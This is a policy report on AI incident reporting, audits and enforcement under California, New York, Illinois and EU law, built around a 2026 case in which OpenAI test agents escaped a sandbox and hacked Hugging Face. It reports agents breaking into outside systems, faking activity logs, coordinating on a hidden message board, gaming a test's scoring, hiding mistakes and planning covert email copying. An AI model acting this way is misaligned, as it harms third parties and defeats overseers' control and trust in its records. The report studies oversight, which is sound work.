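In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI hadn't released. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and as far as anyone knows nobody had told them to break in. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

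OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible.

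### The four categories of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident, although only California's law was in force in July.

| Category | What has to happen | Did the Hugging Face hack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
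| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

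Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

Only the deception category could cover the hack. Arnold and Llerena examined its three conditions soon after OpenAI's announcement and found all of them uncertain.

The agents appeared to deceive OpenAI when they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, though they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. In July, the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, when outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That would be a fairly clear example of subverting a developer's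 monitoring.

The law's reporting rule excludes behaviour that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Press accounts have described this exclusion too broadly. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local wrote that the rule covers incidents outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the statute's wording supports them. OpenAI's test measured hacking on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't designed it to find out whether the models would deceive the company or attack a real business.

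If a developer tests whether a model will lie to its monitors and it does, the exclusion applies and the developer doesn't have to report the lie. The exclusion doesn't apply if the model forges its logs during a test of its hacking skills. Under the interpretation in press accounts, no deception during any test would be reportable. That would be a large gap, because several of the 2026 incidents began in tests.

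**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking could make an agent's actions more serious, but so could most improvements in AI. A hack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is far less severe than a mass-casualty event.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side, and a court could rule either way. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the damage can be to intangible property. Hundreds of agents evaded OpenAI's control and attacked a company for about two days, which seems like at least some evidence that a much more expensive attack has become more likely.

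On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke before the investigators published their findings about the logs, and his opinion doesn't bind a court. But his office receives the reports, so developers will probably treat his answer as a guide to what they must report.

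Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What a valid report would have contained

Even if the rule had applied, OpenAI could have complied in a few sentences. The state's form is very short, and the statute, in AGORA's copy, requires only "a short and plain statement" describing the incident. Counting from 19 July, OpenAI would have had until 3 August to file, and it had already published more than such a statement required on 21 July.

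The report could have left out nearly everything an official would want to know. Arnold and Llerena list dozens of unanswered questions, including:

- how well OpenAI had secured the test environment;
- how long it took to notice the breach, and how it noticed;
- how hard it was to regain control;
- whether earlier incidents should have warned it;
- what safeguards it would use when it resumed testing.

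Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the hack. California's form has no question about earlier warnings like this one. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

### The EU's serious-incident duty

OpenAI told the AI Office about the hack. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack at all.

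The harm requirement is again part of the problem, because the AI Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The hack arguably led to none of these. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. OpenAI has signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so it may have had to report the hack under the Code but not under the Act.

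It's also unclear whether the duty covers unreleased models. The EU's rules mostly apply to models on the European market, which would exclude the more powerful of OpenAI's two models. The Commission could argue that a provider's duties begin during development if it intends to offer the model in Europe. Or it could rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe. Switching off a model's filters for a test doesn't make it a different model, so OpenAI would have a weak objection if it argued that the tested version wasn't the product it sold.

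No EU authority appears to have officially answered either question. The AI Office could give the first answer through its investigation, but it might instead decide the case on other grounds.

### The other incidents

Other companies soon disclosed incidents too. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened.

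The table lists the best-known cases. Its last column covers California's law because no federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents, and it is unclear whether EU law does, for much the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found or revealed it | When it became public | Did California's law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | No, according to state officials |
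| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic revealed it | 30 July 2026 | No, according to Mission Local |
| A Meta model got into outside systems | Months before disclosure | Meta revealed it | Late July or August 2026 | No, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | OpenAI knew; Reuters revealed it | Early September 2026 | No, according to Mission Local |
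| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By September 2026 | OpenAI found it | September 2026; OpenAI told the government a month after finding it | Not clearly |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Nearly two months before disclosure | Google confirmed it when the Wall Street Journal asked | By November 2026 | Not clearly |
| An Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live US government website | May and August 2026 | Anthropic reported it to the government | October 2026 | Not clearly |

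These cases vary widely in seriousness. A model filed the visa applications by accident during a test that used a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, and the State Department processed none of them. This was not a catastrophe, but it shows a model acting on a real government system without its developer's permission.

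The German wiki incident is a harder case. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident doesn't clearly fall under the EU Code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm either. A company can honestly conclude that such an event fits no legal category, even if regulators would want to know about it.

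In the Australian case, OpenAI at first sent its warning to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The delay matters because the owner of a breached system needs to know about the breach quickly, even if the explanation is incomplete.

The table is incomplete. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody outside the other companies has a comparable figure for them.

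### How OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, and became the first major AI lab to call for changes to it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to

- cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them;
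- make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents;
- require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

This would go beyond disclosure by also requiring monitoring and security. But OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would probably meet that definition. The visa applications wouldn't, because the form was open to the public. The takeover of a dormant wiki probably wouldn't either, unless the wiki held confidential information.

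OpenAI also had a commercial reason for its request. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. When OpenAI opposed state rules a year earlier, it warned that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. The moat argument is weaker for SB 53 than for most regulation, because a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations isn't small in the usual sense.

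In September OpenAI repeated its June call for binding national rules. Its head of global affairs added that the company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

A week later, on 16 September, OpenAI published its own disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Employees can flag possible cases of misalignment, and its safety and alignment teams decide what to investigate. OpenAI intends to disclose some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them, which should avoid a repeat of the Australian delay.

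OpenAI published six reports on the same day. In one case, a model that couldn't find a source to cite uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. In others, models hid mistakes from users or left instructions for future versions of themselves. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the earliest case dated from October 2025, eleven months before the reports. OpenAI said the reports weren't a comprehensive account and didn't show how often its models misbehave.

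Under the framework, OpenAI has already disclosed information that no law would have required. On 18 November it reported that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. This had happened only a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI is apparently disclosing incidents faster. The framework's weakness is that OpenAI still decides which incidents qualify. The company has acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

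### How governments responded

In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers "must" immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the federal government. The demand is not based on any statute, and the incident practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

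California went further in September, when Governor Newsom signed an executive order that brought together four outside experts. The order asked them to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. It also told agencies to speed up work on two new acts about AI auditors.

The state published the recommendations on 18 November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives more detail. Under the proposals, the state would

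- set baseline safety standards itself, instead of leaving them to the companies;
- require independent testing throughout training, development and use, by auditors it licenses and perhaps assigns;
- expand the range of incidents that developers must report, and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours;
- make developers show that they can shut their models down, and order an emergency shutdown if a developer can't or won't contain a dangerous system;
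- have the power to limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI, and make developers disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI development;
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

The wider range of reportable incidents would matter much more than the shorter deadline. If the Hugging Face hack wasn't reportable, a 48-hour deadline wouldn't have applied to it.

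Two of the proposals, independent audits and a way to shut models down, revive parts of the vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53 and that the state had designed that law to be updated as threats change.

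On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators can't introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January if they miss the deadline, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

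### Is wider reporting worth the cost?

The case for wider reporting is that governments need to learn about dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND and GovAI, treat how far a risk has materialised as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. The American states mostly chose to require reports only after serious harm. Arnold and Llerena observe that the government and the public will usually already know about the incident by then.

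GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover every case in the table. However, Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as a near miss, an agency could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one.

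OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, which is a much more manageable number. An agency with a few competent staff could read 80 short reports from each leading developer. The rule would need a clear trigger, such as a model acting on systems that its developer had no permission to use. That trigger would cover all seven incidents in the table but exclude a model cheating inside its test environment.

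Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting burden to the seriousness of the incident. Developers could file a brief notice for many incidents and a full account only for the worst ones or when officials request it. This would also let a company focus on containment during an incident. The states' current requirements are so light that extending them to more incidents would cost developers little. Most of the expense would come from monitoring models well enough to notice the incidents, which a careful developer should already be doing.

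Confidentiality is a harder problem. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, which protects companies but prevents other developers from learning from them. GovAI wants developers to share lessons across the industry, but the EU's rules don't routinely require this either. One solution would be to circulate the cause of a failure and the fix without naming the company. This wouldn't always work, because so few companies build frontier models that readers might easily guess which one was involved.

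Wider duties could give companies another reason not to investigate. California sued OpenAI after the company disclosed more than most of its rivals, and other developers may conclude that it's safer to know less or say less. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. These would need limits, or a careless company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it first. A sensible compromise might protect what a company writes in a prompt report but leave the company liable for the conduct described.

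GovAI also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. After Hugging Face learned that an AI agent had attacked it, several days passed before anyone publicly connected the attack to OpenAI. With better tracing, a victim could itself identify the developer and report the incident, so a company would gain less by not looking for incidents.

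## Who can check a company's claims from outside?

Outside researchers already do a fair amount of testing on AI models. To check whether a developer followed its own procedures or whether its reports are true, outsiders need access to the company's internal records. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will require companies to give an auditor that access, starting in 2028.

| What the outsider checks | A typical question | Access needed |
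|---|---|---|
| The model | Could it help someone build a weapon, and do its safeguards hold? | The public version for the safeguards; a version without filters, plus time and computing power, for its full abilities |
| The procedures | Did the company run every test its framework requires before release? | Internal policies, dated test records, and the staff who made the decisions |
| The reports | Does the published summary match what the company found? | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and some way to find what the company left out |

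In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter later confirmed this, according to a bill analysis from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). The users needed only the public product to find the problem. Public access is less useful for finding dangerous abilities, because a released model usually refuses dangerous requests and a tester can't easily tell whether it could have answered. Evaluators therefore want versions without the safety filters, which only the company can supply unless it has published the model's weights.

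A good result on one check is little evidence of a good result on the others. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model, and a model could be harmless even though its developer skipped half the tests it promised. Omissions are the hardest problem to find, because an auditor can compare a published claim with the evidence for it but has to discover an incident that the company never mentioned.

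### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 imposes an audit duty that California and New York law do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

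The audit covers only the act's main section, on frameworks and disclosure. It does not cover the incident-reporting rules, although the National Law Review (2026) describes it as a test of compliance with the whole act. The auditor may still be able to examine incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them, and the company must follow its framework. For example, if the framework requires staff to log every suspected loss of control, the auditor can ask to see the log.

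Another clause lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires outside audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment. This is apparently more than Illinois requires of its own audits.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brought in such experts could qualify. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the audit's result. But the act doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can serve. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor could sell the developer other services.

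The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are understandable, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding months later. The access clause doesn't explicitly let the auditor run the model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a safety test would have to argue that the model itself counts as necessary material.

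According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit report must include

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to enforce them;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
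- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The act doesn't define substantial compliance, so the decision is left to the auditor. If a company runs 39 of the 40 tests its framework requires before a release, that might count as substantial compliance. But if the missing test was the only one on biological weapons, a sensible auditor would call it a material deviation. The act also doesn't require auditors to assess whether the framework includes the right tests, so a company with a vague framework will find its audit easier to pass.

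Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. The audit clause lets officials see the report on request, but only with redactions. Another part of the act exempts unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The company must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

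### California's two acts on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two acts about AI auditing. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what expertise auditors need, how they apply for this status, and when they lose it. An approved organisation can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must be free of the company's control and report every year on its methods and funding. The act's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require AI developers or operators to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

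The act gives companies a modest incentive to get audited anyway. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. The injured person would then have had to prove otherwise. That would have made certification very attractive to developers, but also given them a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

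AB 1405 regulates auditors more widely. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says the same agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can offer or conduct the audits the bill covers. An auditor can't work for a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

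| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it regulates | Developers | Auditors that want official approval | Auditors of compliance with state law |
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, large ones, every year | No | No |
| Key date | Audits begin in January 2028 | Approval criteria due by January 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a developer that promised an audit in its framework would have to get one. California would need a new law to require audits of developers that make no such promise. The expert recommendations that Newsom published in November would require independent testing at every stage of development, but they are only proposals.

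### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models from companies that agree to give them access. Both government bodies have some advantages over private auditors because they don't compete for developers' business and can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private tester might lack.

Tests by outside evaluators can contradict a company's claims, or at least complicate them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, CAISI's findings provided some outside evidence against OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

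OpenAI published these findings in its own system card, so it controlled how much of them the public saw. Neither institute ruled on whether OpenAI had followed its framework. CAISI has no statutory power to demand a frontier model or the records behind a company's safety decisions, and a developer that dislikes its findings can decline to take part next time. The EU's AI Office does have legal power to evaluate models.

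### The investigation of the Hugging Face hack

The fullest outside account of how a company's models behaved inside its own systems concerns OpenAI's July hack of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, published findings on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had suggested that they were trying to steal the answers.

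No outsider could have learned this by testing the public model. The investigators needed records of what the agents wrote to each other, and no law gave a nonprofit the right to see them, so the work depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI deserves some credit for cooperating, since the findings were embarrassing, but a company that can choose whether to admit investigators could refuse after a worse incident.

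Agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so anyone reconstructing events from those logs has to work out which entries to trust. The records may also be incomplete, and investigators can't recover activity that OpenAI never recorded. And investigating one hack doesn't establish how many others there were.

### The promise to embed evaluators

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could watch how staff run tests and how they decide what to do about the results. It is much harder for a company to control what such evaluators see than what goes into a report.

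Both promises are voluntary, and their value depends on the terms. Anthropic had already described good terms in June, in a proposal for legislation that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. An independent evaluator would

- see the unredacted risk report and system cards;
- test the company's most capable models;
- ask questions and get reasonable answers;
- publish a review that states whether it disagrees with the company about the level of risk.

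The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including about how the company behaved during the review. These terms go further than the Illinois audit because the evaluator would judge risk as well as compliance. Amodei also argued in June for binding rules modelled on those for aviation, which would let the government block a model that failed outside tests.

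To measure progress on the September promises, outsiders need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see, and whether they can publish without the company's approval. Under the White House accord, both companies have also agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Hiring one wouldn't by itself fulfil the September promise, because the accord doesn't require the auditor to work inside the company or publish anything.

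### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment on the same arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

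The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

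The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers arranged repeat measurements there too, to compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

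Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Pollution from the factories also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report, cut their emissions. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the main problem seems to have been their incentives rather than a few dishonest individuals.

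Banning payments tied to results probably isn't enough in Illinois. An AI developer can hire a different auditor the following year, as a factory in Gujarat could, so auditors have a reason to please the developer even if their contracts don't tie their pay to the results.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can measure substantial compliance that way. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of factories than with a handful of developers and perhaps equally few auditors. Illinois will also require developers to publish their audit reports, with redactions, so an auditor that approved a company shortly before a disaster might lose its reputation. The experiment tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

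Central payment of auditors looks like the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its act, and it could collect audit fees the same way. Illinois could also hire a second team to repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks. California's expert group has suggested that the state might assign auditors, which would come closest to the Gujarat system.

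### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem that no auditor thought to look for. SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their work involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act protects reports to the authorities and to responsible people inside the company, but not to a newspaper or a watchdog group.

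The limit to catastrophic risk could have left a safety researcher at OpenAI unprotected if they had warned the state about the irregular activity that the company detected in May 2026. The law protects warnings based on a reasonable belief, even if that belief is wrong. But state officials later decided that even the July hack fell below the threshold for a critical safety incident, so OpenAI could have argued that the earlier signs didn't indicate a catastrophic risk.

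SB 53's whistleblower rules let covered employees sue the company themselves, while only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the act. Employees can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois copied most of the protections, but its act creates no private right to sue and doesn't list retaliation among the violations that bring a civil penalty. An employee there would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

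The EU's AI Office has an online tool for reporting AI Act violations, open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that they can report anonymously in any EU language and use a secure inbox to answer officials' questions and follow the case. The tool covers more people than SB 53 does. However, a company may still be able to guess who made an anonymous report if only five people knew the information.

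The office's other two channels aren't anonymous. One is for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The other is open to the public but excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. An independent researcher who found a problem with a frontier model couldn't use any of the three channels to report it, unless they worked with the provider or built a product on its model. They could still write to the AI Office, but there would be no formal procedure for handling the complaint.

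### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Anthropic argued in 2024 that third-party testing should become central to AI policy, but wrote that it wasn't obvious which standards would be appropriate or effective. California still hasn't settled that question. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The final act requires an agency to set criteria for the auditors and convene working groups to help identify standards. The state may therefore approve auditors before there is agreement on what they should measure.

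There are also few people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and developers want to hire those people. For example, Singer and colleagues note in the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 that one member of their writing group now works for Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives incident reports, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

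Security is also an obstacle, because each outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible way to steal it. Secure rooms and background checks reduce this risk, but they slow audits and shrink the pool of possible auditors.

Companies can also cite security or trade secrets to hide embarrassing facts. Illinois law partly addresses this. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and checks compliance with the section that limits redaction, and can therefore report that a company removed more than the law allows. The company could then try to redact that criticism from the published audit, but it would have to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

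## What happens when a company breaks a rule or a promise?

A very large developer that broke one of the American frontier AI laws could earn back the maximum fine in an hour or two. The EU could fine the same company hundreds of millions of dollars. There is no set penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, but governments can sue over promises that mislead people, and California is now suing OpenAI on those grounds.

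### How large the fines are

Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual turnover, or about $38,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time to earn it | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes | The state Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 26 minutes, then 79 | The state Attorney General |
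| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 26 minutes, then 79 | The state Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($600 million) | 11 days | The European Commission |

New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Hochul's amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million. The EU's €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, it would be 30% of a year's sales.

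SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a developer skipped five tests it had promised in its framework, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or five. Even five violations would cost the $20 billion company at most $5 million.

Keeping a safety promise can cost a company more than the fine for breaking it. If a promised test delayed a new model by a week, and that model brought in 5% of the company's revenue, the delay would cost about $19 million in sales. A company that cared only about money would skip the test in California even if it were certain to pay the $1 million fine. In the EU, the same company would do the test if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above about 3%. Real companies also worry about their reputations and losing staff, but the American fines add very little to those worries.

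In each state, the fine also depends on the priorities of one elected official.

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and does most of this work through the AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act give it a ladder of powers:

1. **Request information.** The provider must hand over its technical documentation and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance.
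2. **Evaluate the model.** The office can do this if the information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.
3. **Require corrective measures.** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found.
4. **Restrict the model.** It can require the provider to limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
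5. **Impose a fine.** The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond first. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission doesn't have to use its enforcement powers in a fixed order. For instance, it can fine a provider for refusing access to a model without first showing that the model is dangerous.

Before requiring measures, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. This is the most direct way in any of these laws to turn a company's promise into a legal duty, and it doesn't require proof that the promise misled anyone.

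The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. Accounts differ on whether it sent them on 24 or 29 August, but the 24th is probably right because the 29th was a Saturday. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has been accused of breaking the rules, and no fine or market restriction appears to have followed by early December. The office is also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack.

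It is unclear whether a company may ignore a "simple" request under the AI Act. The term comes from other areas of EU law, such as competition law, where a company can decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, while a request by formal decision is compulsory. The AI Act's articles don't make this distinction. Article 101 allows fines both for failing to comply with a request and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 91 gives some support to the view that answering a simple request is optional, because it requires the request to warn only about fines for bad answers, not about fines for silence. But because Article 101 allows fines for refusal, a provider would be unwise to treat any request as optional.

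Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 employees, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Many of them work on research funding, innovation or other parts of the Act. A few specialists can read a long model report and ask sensible questions about it, but repeating a developer's tests on several frontier models a year would take far more people. The office can also appoint outside experts, which helps if it can find some who don't depend on the companies for work.

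### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC has a similar power over deceptive practices nationwide. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions.

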